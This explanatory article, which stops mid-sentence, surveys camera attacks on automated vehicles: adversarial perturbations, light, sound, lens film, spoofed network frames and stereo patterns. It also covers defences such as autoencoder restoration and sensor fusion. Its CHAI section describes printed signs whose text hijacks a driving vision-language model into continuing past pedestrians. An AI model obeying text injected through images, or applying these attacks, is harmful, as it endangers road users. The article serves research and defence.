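# Camera sensor attacks on automated driving, and defences by spatio-temporal autoencoders and multi-sensor fusion

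## How driving software depends on cameras, and where an attacker can interfere

An automated vehicle senses the road with cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and, on some models, LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Cameras supply most of the information the software uses to interpret the scene. In practice, only they provide the colour of a traffic light or the number on a speed-limit sign. Manufacturers differ in how many other sensors they add. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla, against 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi.

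A camera sensor attack is any deliberate act that makes the image reaching the perception software differ from the one an undisturbed camera would deliver. The attacker may shine a light at the lens, fix a printed pattern to a road sign, or alter the image data inside the car. Engineers have proposed two learned defences. One repairs the image before the perception software processes it, and the other uses a different kind of sensor to check or replace the camera.

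Learned perception adds a weakness beyond the software and network flaws that ordinary vehicle cybersecurity deals with. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues explained it in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, written in 2021 for the EU's cybersecurity agency and its Joint Research Centre. A learned model follows implicit rules drawn from the statistics of its training data, which nobody wrote down or can inspect line by line. An attacker can exploit these rules with paint on the road or a sticker on a stop sign, without touching the car's computers. In 2021, the evidence came from theoretical analysis and from experiments in laboratories and other controlled settings.

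### From the lens to the perception model

Light passes through the lens onto the image sensor, an array of light-sensitive elements. These elements register only shades of grey, as *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) notes, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them. In the usual mosaic, the Bayer pattern, each two-by-two block has one red, one blue and two green filters. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey), describe the next steps. A readout circuit turns the analogue values into numbers, often row by row. This is called a rolling shutter, and the top and bottom of a frame therefore record slightly different moments. The sensor chip makes some initial corrections and, in cars, often merges several exposures to cope with glare and shadow. It then sends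 the data to the image signal processor over a standard camera link, or a coaxial cable for longer runs.

That processor turns raw readings into a picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the steps in approximate order: subtract the sensor's black level, replace defective pixels, reconstruct full colour at each pixel from the mosaic, remove noise, balance white, correct colour, compress the range of brightness, and encode the result. Many processors also crop or shrink the image to the size the perception model requires. Software then uses the finished image to set exposure and gain, so a disturbance in one frame can change how the camera takes the next.

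An attacker can interfere at every stage. In front of the lens, a sticker or a projected image changes the scene, and a strong beam saturates the sensor. At the lens and the sensor, sound can disturb a movable lens, electromagnetic interference can distort the signal, and flickering light can leave stripes across the frame because the sensor is read out row by row. The sensor can also register infrared light that people nearby do not notice. On the link, an attacker can inject manipulated image data. In the signal processor, a crafted picture can hide content that appears only after the picture is shrunk. In the software, an attacker can alter the finished image or slow its processing.

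Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers and scored the attacks from 1 to 5 under ISO 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard, based on how much harm each attack could do and how easy it is to carry out. Injecting data on the camera link scored only 1 despite its major impact, because it requires purpose-built equipment, several experts and access within centimetres. Six attacks on the sensor layer scored 4 or 5. They need little or no knowledge of the car's software, and most work at distances of up to ten metres. Attacks further along the pipeline tend to do more damage but often require the attacker to break into the vehicle's software first. The scores are the reviewers' judgements about published experiments, so they are a limited guide to which attacks criminals are likely to attempt.

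### What the perception model computes

Three tasks account for most of the experiments on camera attacks. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Object detection draws a box around each object and gives the box a class and a confidence score. Depth estimation assigns each pixel a distance from the camera.

The simplest score for segmentation is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label. Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter. For one class it divides the overlap between the predicted and the true region by their combined area:

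$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{true}|}{|\text{predicted} \cup \text{true}|}$$

In a 100-pixel image, for example, a car covers 20 pixels and road covers the other 80. A model labels 25 pixels as car, and 15 of those labels are correct. The overlap is 15 and the combined area is 20 + 25 − 15 = 30, so the IoU for car is 0.5. For road, the overlap is 70 and the combined area is 85, so the IoU is 0.82. The mean over the classes, written mIoU, is 0.66. Pixel accuracy is 85%, because only 15 pixels have the wrong label. The difference between the two measures matters for safety, because missing a pedestrian who fills two of the 100 pixels would lower accuracy by only two percentage points but reduce the IoU for the class "pedestrian" to zero.

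Mean average precision (mAP) measures detection accuracy. A predicted box counts as correct when its IoU with a true box of the same class passes a threshold, commonly 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class. The mAP is the mean of these values over all classes and ranges from 0 to 1.

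For depth, the mean absolute error averages the size of the mistake over the $N$ pixels with a known distance:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat d_i - d_i|$$

Here $\hat d_i$ is the estimated distance at pixel $i$ and $d_i$ is the true distance. An average error of one metre can mean that every pixel is off by one metre, or that the tenth of the image showing the car ahead is off by ten metres and the rest is correct, which is far worse for a braking system.

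None of these scores measures harm on the road, because the model's output passes to software that tracks objects over time, predicts their movement, plans a path and controls the vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced errors along this chain in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones. They stressed that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm to the whole system. For example, a patch that hides an obstacle can cause a collision only if the detector misses the obstacle reliably from frame to frame and at close range, and no other sensor corrects the mistake.

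### Kinds of attack and what the attacker knows

Researchers from the universities of Cyprus and Patras classified camera attacks for CARAMEL, an EU research project on vehicle cybersecurity. Their paper, *Towards Artificial-Intelligence-Based Cybersecurity for Robustifying Automated Driving Systems Against Camera Sensor Attacks* (Kyrkou, Papachristodoulou and colleagues, 2020), first divides attacks by where they happen. Some change the physical scene and need no access to the car. Others tamper with the camera data through malicious software that the attacker has installed in the vehicle. The paper also distinguishes changes that the attacker optimises against a model from plain deterioration of the image. The researchers made this second distinction for data tampering, but it also applies to changes in the scene.

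| | Optimised against a model | Plain deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| **Change to the physical scene** | Adversarial patch: a visible printed pattern, for instance on a sign | Lane markings altered or removed |
| **Tampering with camera data** | Adversarial perturbation: pixel changes often too small for people to notice | Added noise or lines, blanked-out regions |

Attacks that aim light or sound at the sensor do not fit clearly into this table, because they neither change the objects on the road nor require breaking into the car's software. Kyrkou and colleagues use "camera sensor attack" only for tampering with the data, which is narrower than the sense given at the start.

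The two rows also differ in how much control the attacker has. An attacker inside the software can set each pixel exactly, but one who prints a patch cannot. Kyrkou and colleagues pointed out that it would be hard to change a scene so that a specific pixel in the camera's image takes a specific value. A patch is also fixed once printed, while the camera's view of it changes as the car moves. Attackers partly overcome this by optimising the pattern over many simulated views, and Zhang and colleagues judge such attacks on moving vehicles difficult but possible.

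Attackers are also limited by what they know about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker does not. Gupta and Passerone describe how an attacker can work without this knowledge. The attacker can build a substitute model, optimise an attack against it and hope that the result transfers to the real one. Alternatively, the attacker can query the real model many times and adjust the image according to its confidence scores, or its final decisions if only those are available. Deterioration requires no knowledge of the model, so Kyrkou and colleagues reasoned that it should be the more common threat, though they had no count of incidents to support this.

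### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Developers train a segmentation network on images with a label for every pixel, usually by adjusting the network's parameters to reduce the average cross-entropy loss, as *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes for driving. At each pixel the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true class, so the loss is small when the model is confident and right. The standard attack methods keep the parameters fixed and change the image's pixels to increase the loss.

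Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\hat x = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

- $x$ is the original image, as a list of pixel values, and $\hat x$ the attacked one.
- $y$ is the correct label, or for segmentation the correct label of every pixel.
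- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $J$ for the loss.
- $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value changes.
- $\text{sign}$ keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero).
- $\varepsilon$ is the strength, the most that any pixel value may change.

This version is untargeted because the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance, puts it in place of $y$, and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes that label more likely.

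Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why these small changes have large effects. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The total change grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only $\varepsilon$, and a camera image has millions of pixels. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, so on average the changes cancel. A deterioration attack must therefore be plainly visible to do as much damage as an optimised perturbation too small to see.

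One step follows the gradient at the starting image only, and the gradient changes as the image does. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore took many small steps, a method known as projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

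Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The set $\mathcal S$ holds the allowed changes, normally all those that change no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside that limit to the nearest allowed value. FGSM takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images and reached very similar losses almost every time. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better, and PGD became the usual benchmark.

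Attacking a segmentation model is more complicated because the attacker has to change thousands of predictions at once. The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a few pixels that the model already labels wrongly can dominate the average, and the attack then keeps making those predictions worse instead of changing the correct ones. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) write in *TsallisPGD* that early studies used such inefficient attacks, which led researchers to believe that segmentation models were more robust than image classifiers. Newer attacks give more weight to the pixels that are still correct.

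### The CARAMEL measurements of 2020 and later results

Kyrkou and colleagues tested both kinds of tampering with camera data on images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. To test deterioration, they added increasing levels of random noise and compared three segmentation models with different backbones, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The largest, ResNet101, kept the highest accuracy, but its pixel accuracy still fell by almost half at the highest noise level. In one example, the cyclists vanished from the predicted map.

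To test optimised perturbations, they trained another model, DeepLabV3 with a ResNet50 backbone, on CARLA images. At strength 1, its IoU was 53% under untargeted FGSM and 49% under the iterated, targeted version; at strength 12, it was 35% and 18%. Cars and traffic lights disappeared from the predictions.

These numbers have mostly historical value. The paper gives no IoU for the same model on clean images, so a reader cannot tell how much of the shortfall at strength 1 came from the attack. It also gives no unit for the strength, which is probably measured in steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The noise test and the perturbation test used different models and different scores, so their results cannot be compared. The predictions did not control a vehicle, so the results apply only to labels on images.

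Later work suggests that the 2020 attacks were weak. Matyasko and colleagues attacked PSPNet, a standard segmentation model, on Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs. With changes limited to one brightness step out of 255, plain PGD with 300 iterations cut the model's mIoU from 68.6 to 1.0, and the strongest newer attacks cut it to 0.0. With a limit of a quarter of a step, plain PGD still cut it to 12.9. An ordinary 8-bit image stores only whole steps, so rounding would erase the quarter-step change but not the one-step change. To use the smaller change, an attacker would have to insert it after the software has converted the image to numbers that allow fractions of a step.

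*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, provides similar evidence. Almost every segmentation model failed completely when attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The benchmark also covers ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, which DeepLabV3, the architecture in the CARAMEL perturbation test, handled notably poorly. Resistance to optimised attacks was only weakly related to resistance to corruption, so a defence that works against noise still needs to be tested against optimised perturbations.

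### Two defences and the tests that judge them

Kyrkou and colleagues showed that simple smoothing filters leave traces of the noise behind and blur images that nobody has attacked. They proposed to train a network to do the repair instead. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $f$, which compresses an image into a shorter description, and a decoder $g$, which rebuilds the image from it. Developers train a denoising autoencoder on pairs of a clean image $x$ and a damaged copy $\tilde x$, typically by minimising

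$$\|g(f(\tilde x)) - x\|^2,$$

the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the clean one. The short description has little room for random speckle, and the training pairs teach the decoder what roads and cars normally look like. It can still only guess at what a blanked-out region contained. A spatio-temporal autoencoder, such as the later DriveGuard from the University of Cyprus, also takes in earlier video frames, in which the missing object may still be visible. When the aim is to remove adversarial perturbations before the perception model runs, researchers call the repair purification.

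The alternative is to use another sensor. LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness and glare affect it little. Kyrkou and colleagues suggested using a second view of the same scene to find discrepancies. CARAMEL planned to run its detection methods on a separate anti-hacking device connected to the vehicle's data buses.

The effect of a camera attack depends largely on where the designer combines the sensors' data. Early fusion merges raw data, mid-level fusion merges the features that a network has extracted from each sensor, and late fusion merges finished outputs such as lists of objects. Gupta and Passerone point out that in early and mid-level fusion, a corrupted camera signal can spread into the shared representation before anything has checked it. They note that late fusion keeps each sensor's result separate and easier to compare, but may lose some of the benefit of combining evidence,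 such as recognising an object that is faint in both sensors' data.

Tests of these defences differ greatly in what they can prove. An experiment that aims light or sound at a real camera can establish that an attack is physically possible. An easier method is to corrupt recorded or simulated frames with a program and compare the model's scores before and after repair, but this measures the defence only against the kinds of damage the experimenter chose. Optimised perturbations are a harder test, and the hardest is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets both the defence and the model. Without an adaptive attack, a defence may score well only because the attacks were not designed to defeat it.

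Most of these tests end with a score on a set of images. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on its perception and its actions change what the camera records next, so a small error can correct itself or grow into a crash. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software in CARLA, used this method and described it as still rare in the field. Perturbing only some of the frames significantly degraded the driving. The study's attack detector performed well, but only against attackers who did not know about it.

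## Experiments on physical cameras

Researchers have successfully attacked working cameras with pulsed light, striped patterns, scratched lens covers, film stuck over the lens and false frames sent through the car's internal network. How much of the true scene remains in the video varies by attack, and largely determines whether a neural network that repairs images could undo the damage.

| What happens to the true scene | Attacks with this effect | What a restorer can use |
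|---|---|---|
| Degraded but still present | Glare, blur caused by sound, streaks from a scratched lens cover | The detail left in the frame |
| Missing from this frame, present in others | Pulsed light that darkens some frames, a short burst of false frames | Earlier frames |
| Missing from every frame | Film that turns the camera's view away from part of the road, a long run of false frames | Nothing |
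| Recorded correctly and misread | Patterns that confuse stereo depth, printed signs that a language model obeys | Nothing, because the image has no damage |

The reason lies in how developers train these networks. At best, a network trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of all the clean images that fit what it received:

$$\hat x_t = \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \mid \tilde x_t, \tilde x_{t-1}, \dots, \tilde x_{t-k}\big]$$

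Here $x_t$ is the clean version of the current frame, the symbols with a tilde are the frames as received, and $k$ is the number of earlier frames the network reads (zero for an ordinary denoising autoencoder). If an attack dims a pedestrian but leaves them faintly visible, nearly all the clean images that fit the input contain the pedestrian, so their average does too. The same holds if the pedestrian has vanished from the current frame but appears in one of the earlier frames. If the pedestrian appears in none of these frames, the network can rely only on its training data. If one in 100 similar training scenes had a pedestrian at that spot, the output there is 99 parts road to one part pedestrian, and a detector will find an empty road. That may be more dangerous than a blank patch, which shows that something is wrong.

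When the camera has recorded the scene correctly, the received frame is already the clean frame, so a perfect restorer would return it unchanged, including whatever misled the perception software.

### Pulsed light against high-dynamic-range cameras

Cameras that merge short and long exposures into one frame, a technique called temporal high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging, rely on the light staying about the same from one exposure to the next. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption by aiming a pulsing light at the camera. If $X_b$ is what exposure $b$ would normally record and $Q_b$ is the extra light that falls into it, the camera outputs

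$$I = \mathcal H(X_1 + Q_1, \dots, X_n + Q_n),$$

where $\mathcal H$ stands for the manufacturer's merging and processing. A steady lamp adds light in proportion to the length of each exposure, as any bright object would. Pulses can fall mostly into one exposure and miss another, so the exposures contradict each other. Manufacturers rarely publish $\mathcal H$, so the researchers could not calculate how a given camera would react and had to measure it.

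The experiments used seven cameras indoors in low light, from two metres away. The comparison recordings used either a steady light of the same measured brightness or a light flashing at random frequencies. A frame counted as extremely dark if its brightness was at least 80% lower than in the comparison recording. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50.0% of frames were extremely dark relative to steady light and 24.9% relative to random flashing. On a Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a surveillance camera, the rate was about a third against either comparison.

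These rates need careful interpretation because the comparison recordings were brightly lit. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under attack. The attacked picture was only about a fifth darker than the ordinary dim one, but that is still strange with a lamp pointed at the camera. The camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared mode, as it would in the dark, in all ten attack trials and in none of the 20 trials with the other lights. On the iPhone, half the frames collapsed under attack, and the rest were more than three times as bright as under steady light, so they were not clean either.

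Other cameras reacted differently. A Kodak camera and a Raspberry Pi AI Camera mostly produced brighter images than under steady light. An onn-brand indoor camera lost almost half the contrast between the target and its background without going dark overall. A Raspberry Pi camera running without HDR lost at least half its brightness in 27% to 30% of frames, though it rarely went nearly black. Pulsed light evidently disturbs ordinary cameras as well, and the merging of exposures probably accounts only for the most extreme darkening.

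The eighth device was a comma 3X, which runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. With the car parked and the light three metres in front of the camera, the image region around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. In the worst frame, the contrast between cone and background (relative to image noise) fell by 90.8%. In most frames, however, the region became brighter. The areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian also became brighter, and the main damage there was glare. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red, blocked path when an object stood ahead, but under attack it showed neither. The researchers did not observe the software's internal state, so they could not tell whether it had failed to detect the object or stopped planning for some other reason.

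Distance and daylight limit the attack considerably. In simulation, the attack changed daytime brightness by less than about 8% even at the closest range, and its effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres. A car at 40 km/h covers ten metres in less than a second, so a fixed roadside light has very little time to affect the camera. Zhang and colleagues also noted that camera attacks depend on the driving scenario and lighting.

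Domeke and colleagues also tried filtering the exposures inside the camera, before the camera merges them. Their filter checks the brightness of each exposure and leaves out one that deviates too far. In 756 simulated night-time cases, it found the corrupted exposure every time, never rejected a clean one, and cut the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. Its advantage over a network that works on the finished image is that it can use the intact exposures, which the perception software never receives. But the researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures, never another one or several at once. The unoptimised prototype also added about 109 milliseconds per image, more than the 50 milliseconds between frames at 20 frames per second.

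### Stripes, blur and scratches

Some attacks damage only the part of the image that matters. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier then read it as 80 km/h. In another, called GhostStripe, light-emitting diodes exploited the camera's row-by-row readout to mark the image with stripes that people at the scene could not see. In both cases the image still contains the sign beneath the disturbance, so a restorer has some detail to work from. Gupta and Passerone also describe retroreflective patches on signs, which mislead a classifier only at night, when the car's headlights light them up. A restorer would struggle with these patches because they are real objects that the camera has recorded correctly.

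The Poltergeist attack uses sound to blur a camera's images without changing the light that reaches it. Many cameras have a stabiliser, which measures shaking with a motion sensor and shifts the lens or the image to compensate. The sound makes the motion sensor register movement while the camera is still, and the stabiliser's correction then blurs the image, which can make an object detector miss or misidentify objects. Blur spreads each point of the scene over neighbouring pixels without removing it altogether, so it is one of the more promising kinds of damage to repair, unless it spreads so far that fine detail is lost in the noise.

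In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) put a small scratch on a transparent cover in front of the camera lens. A bright, compact light such as a headlight then produced a streak near the vehicle carrying it, but the image looked normal when no such light was present. The streak interferes with outlines, shading, the place where an object meets the road, and other cues that a model uses to estimate depth from a single image.

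On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the attack made target vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away, depending on the intended error. At those limits, the model would estimate the distance to a car 30 metres ahead as about 20 or 41 metres. In physical tests, acrylic and glass covers also caused depth errors well above the model's normal fluctuation. The attacker needs time alone with the camera, approximate knowledge of its optics and of the type of model, and targets that keep appearing in roughly the same part of the image.

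A restorer might be able to remove the streak, because most of the vehicle remains visible behind it. Earlier frames would help less than usual, because the streak moves with the headlight and is likely to cover the same part of the vehicle in each frame. The streak also looks like ordinary flare from a worn lens. A network trained on clean images would have to learn to remove such flare, and one trained on recordings from worn cameras might learn to reproduce it.

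### False frames on the in-vehicle network

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, attacked the connection between the camera and the driving computer rather than the camera itself. They used a Kia Niro fitted with an experimental computer, which received uncompressed images from the camera over an Ethernet network with no cryptographic protection. They assumed that the attacker had already broken into another device on that network and wanted to stop the car without damaging it, for example to steal its cargo.

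Their tool could replace whole frames with a picture of a stop sign or a red light, replace a horizontal stripe covering less than a tenth of the frame, or insert only the sign into a stripe copied from the previous genuine frame. MobileNetV3, an object detector that stood in for the car's driving logic, recognised the false signs. The experiment therefore shows that false images can reach the computer and pass as real, but not that a car would stop.

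A passive check that compared the colours in consecutive frames detected every full-frame stop sign in the researchers' own recordings, with no false alarms. When they inserted only the sign, using a larger and more varied public dataset, neither of the two image-based detectors they evaluated did better than random guessing.

Peri and Wool then had the defence change the width of each frame by a few pixels at random. The attacker does not know the current width, and a sign inserted at the wrong width comes out slanted and in the wrong colours, so the detector usually fails to recognise it. To stop the car, they estimated, the driving software must detect the sign continuously for at least 2.58 seconds, or 52 frames at 20 frames per second. If each frame has one of $2^b$ equally likely widths and the attacker guesses independently each time, the chance of guessing 52 in a row is

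$$\left(\frac{1}{2^b}\right)^{52}.$$

Even with two possible widths ($b = 1$), this probability is about one in 4.5 quadrillion. In the road recordings, the attack's best result was a stop sign lasting 0.2 seconds, with a probability of 0.2%. The defence assumes that the attacker cannot read the commands that set the width and cannot rebuild a frame in real time. A more capable attacker might do either, and cryptographic authentication of the video would be a more general remedy.

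The duration of such an attack matters as much to a restorer as its size. A restorer can easily fill in a single false frame from the genuine frames around it. Over 52 frames, however, a car travelling steadily at 40 km/h covers almost 29 metres, so the last genuine frame no longer shows what is directly ahead. A small inserted sign leaves most of each frame intact, but the restorer must first detect that the sign is false, and a well-made insertion looks like a real stop sign.

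### Film and lenses over the camera

Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich shifted the view of cameras and LiDAR units by covering them with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. They tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle in *Perspective-Shift Attacks*, which USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) list as the conference's best paper. A shift of 20° significantly affected camera-based lane detection and LiDAR-based tracking of the vehicle's own movement. The researchers concluded that it could send a car into the opposite lane. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, pointed out that the attacker must touch the sensor to apply the film, but the sensors are on the outside of the car and few owners check them for tape.

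If the software still assumes the camera's original direction, a 20° shift makes an object 20 metres straight ahead appear about seven metres to one side, or roughly two lane widths. Object detectors' confidence fell only slightly, because the picture was still sharp and the objects still looked normal. A monitor that checks only for blurred images or falling confidence would probably miss the attack.

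Software that knew the angle could move the objects back to their correct positions, but it could not recover the part of the road that had fallen outside the camera's view. Another camera or a LiDAR might cover the gap, but the same film works on LiDAR, and an attacker who can reach the camera may be able to reach the LiDAR too. Calipari and colleagues proposed looking for physical traces of the film in the sensor data and checking whether the scene makes sense, for instance whether the lane is where it should be.

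He and colleagues describe LensAttack, in which an extra lens in front of the camera biases depth estimates made from single images. A magnifying lens, for example, makes every object look larger and therefore closer than it is. No objects are missing, but every frame shows them at the wrong scale, so an autoencoder that compares the current image with earlier ones would detect no inconsistency. Correcting the error would require information from outside the video, such as a LiDAR measurement or the known size of an object.

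### Patterns that mislead stereo depth

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. For each point in one image, the software searches for the same point in the other and measures the horizontal shift $d$ between them, in pixels. The distance is then

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the two lenses. On a surface with regular stripes, several positions match almost equally well. If the true shift is ten pixels and the software settles on eight, the surface appears 25% farther away.

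Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control this error precisely. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which influence which match the software selects. They made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. They also tested Intel's RealSense D435 camera, two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR.

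In a real-world driving test at a controlled facility, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception software estimated part of it to be closer than it was, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The demonstration at speeds of up to 40 km/h took place in the CARLA simulator.

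Other groups have found similar weaknesses. In 2022, Zhou, Yan and colleagues presented DoubleStar, which projected light from two sources to make ZED and RealSense cameras detect nonexistent obstacles. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes patches with regularly spaced, repeated textures that also misled a RealSense camera in real conditions. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, said that the same errors can arise without an attacker, and that a striped fence is enough to cause one. The problem is therefore relevant to ordinary safety testing, even if a manufacturer considers deliberate attacks unlikely.

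Restoring the images would not help, because the pattern is physically on the car and both lenses record it accurately. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective. Their own defence works at the matching stage, where the ambiguity arises, and uses the similarity scores of candidate matches to detect and suppress false depths. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to repeated patterns.

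### Printed signs that hijack a language model

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. DriveLM, for example, answers a series of questions, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, before choosing the car's action. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems with signs that people can easily read. The attacks succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM and at least 87% of tests on a real robotic vehicle.

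Whether a written command works can depend on the sign's appearance. In one example, DriveLM ignored a sign reading "Proceed" and stopped for pedestrians, but went ahead when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. The researchers therefore searched for effective wording and then adjusted the sign's appearance and position, testing each version on several images of the scene so that it would also work on new ones. They needed no access to the model's internals, but assumed that the attacker knew the system's instructions and could query the model.

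The model can recognise a hazard and still choose an unsafe action. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes how DriveLM chose to follow a sign's instruction to turn left while pedestrians were crossing. Burbano and colleagues concluded that a sign can override safety considerations even when the model recognises the pedestrians. On the robotic vehicle, the model identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision but still judged it safe to continue.

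A sharper image would only make the sign easier to read. A restorer could in principle learn to erase text, but it would then erase speed limits and diversion notices too. LiDAR would also be of limited use, since it would confirm pedestrians the model had already seen. The researchers suggest protecting the language model itself with filters that check text found in images, training that stops the model from treating any text as an instruction, and authentication of text-based commands. The 81.8% figure is the share of decisions changed in the attacker's favour. It is a poor guide to the number of collisions, since a separate safety system might still brake.

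### From demonstrations to risk on the road

The stereo test shows that a pattern can still cause braking after passing through real lenses, matching software and a driving framework. Success rates from such tests are harder to generalise to traffic, because researchers usually choose conditions that favour the attack. For example, Domeke and colleagues used earlier trials to choose where to place their light in the OpenPilot test, and called the setup a favourable stress test.

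These experiments also do not show how often anyone attacks a car in this way. Two speakers at VehicleSec 2026 addressed the frequency of vehicle attacks in general, according to the USENIX programme. Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, said there was little evidence that attacks like the remote takeovers demonstrated by researchers happen outside research. André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity said that confirmed incidents were still mostly vehicle theft and chip tuning, the unauthorised modification of engine software. Some camera attacks could go uncounted, because investigators may attribute a scratched cover or a burst of glare to wear or bad luck. This makes the number uncertain, but it is not evidence that the number is high.

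The effect on a complete vehicle is also unsettled. Two of the research teams expect different things from additional sensors, but neither tested its expectation on such a vehicle. Peri and Wool argue that other sensors would not prevent a false stop, because many driving systems respond to a confident detection from a single sensor as a precaution. Domeke and colleagues expect that radar or LiDAR may still provide evidence of an obstacle that the camera has lost, though they do not consider this guaranteed. Both could be right, because one team is concerned with false stops and the other with missed obstacles. If a system brakes whenever any one sensor detects a hazard, an attacker can cause a false stop through the camera alone, but must defeat every sensor to hide a real obstacle. Requiring two sensors to agree makes false stops harder to cause but real obstacles easier to hide.

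## Restoration tests on artificially degraded images

Researchers rarely have a clean copy of an image that an attack or dirt has spoiled, because two drives along the same street never produce matching frames. In most tests of restoration methods, they therefore use software to degrade clean recordings, then compare the restored images with the originals.

Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides (2021) tested a spatio-temporal autoencoder in this way in *DriveGuard*. The work was part of CARAMEL, the project behind the 2020 noise measurements, and dealt only with deterioration attacks. The researchers placed the autoencoder in front of the perception model so that one autoencoder could protect several models. Training on damaged images would instead have to be repeated for each model.

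### Three versions of the network

The simplest version is a plain autoencoder with four encoding and four decoding layers. Its encoder uses convolutions, which slide small filters across the image and compute a weighted sum of the values under each filter. Each layer produces a set of maps, or channels, one of which might respond to vertical edges. The maps become coarser from layer to layer, so the decoder receives a description that has lost fine detail such as thin poles and lane markings.

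The second version recovers some of this detail through skip connections, which carry the output of an encoder layer directly to a decoder layer. DriveGuard has two, one from the first encoder layer to the third decoder layer and one from the third encoder layer to the second decoder layer (one passage of the paper gives the decoder layers in the opposite order). Skip connections can carry noise as easily as detail, so the decoder has to learn to separate the two.

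The third version adds the previous frame as input. A second stream of two encoding layers processes it alongside the current frame, and the third encoding layer receives the joined outputs of both streams. The skip connection from the first layer still carries detail from the current frame only, so that objects stay where that frame shows them.

Suppose a car travels at 40 km/h with a camera that takes 20 frames per second and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A post 10 metres ahead and two metres to the side appears 200 pixels from the centre of the image. One frame later, the car is 0.56 metres closer and the post appears 212 pixels from the centre. A decoder that received sharp edges from both frames might draw the post twice. In the coarser maps deeper in the network, the two positions are only a few cells apart, and later layers can learn to match them. The drawback is that when part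 of the current frame is blank, the decoder has no sharp detail for the gap and must fill it from the coarser maps of the earlier frame.

To keep the encoder small, the researchers used depthwise separable convolutions. An ordinary layer with 3×3 filters that turns 64 channels into 128 needs a weight for every combination of filter position, input channel and output channel:

$$3 \times 3 \times 64 \times 128 = 73{,}728.$$

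A separable layer splits the job into two steps. It first applies one 3×3 filter to each input channel, and then mixes the 64 channels at each pixel to produce the 128 new ones:

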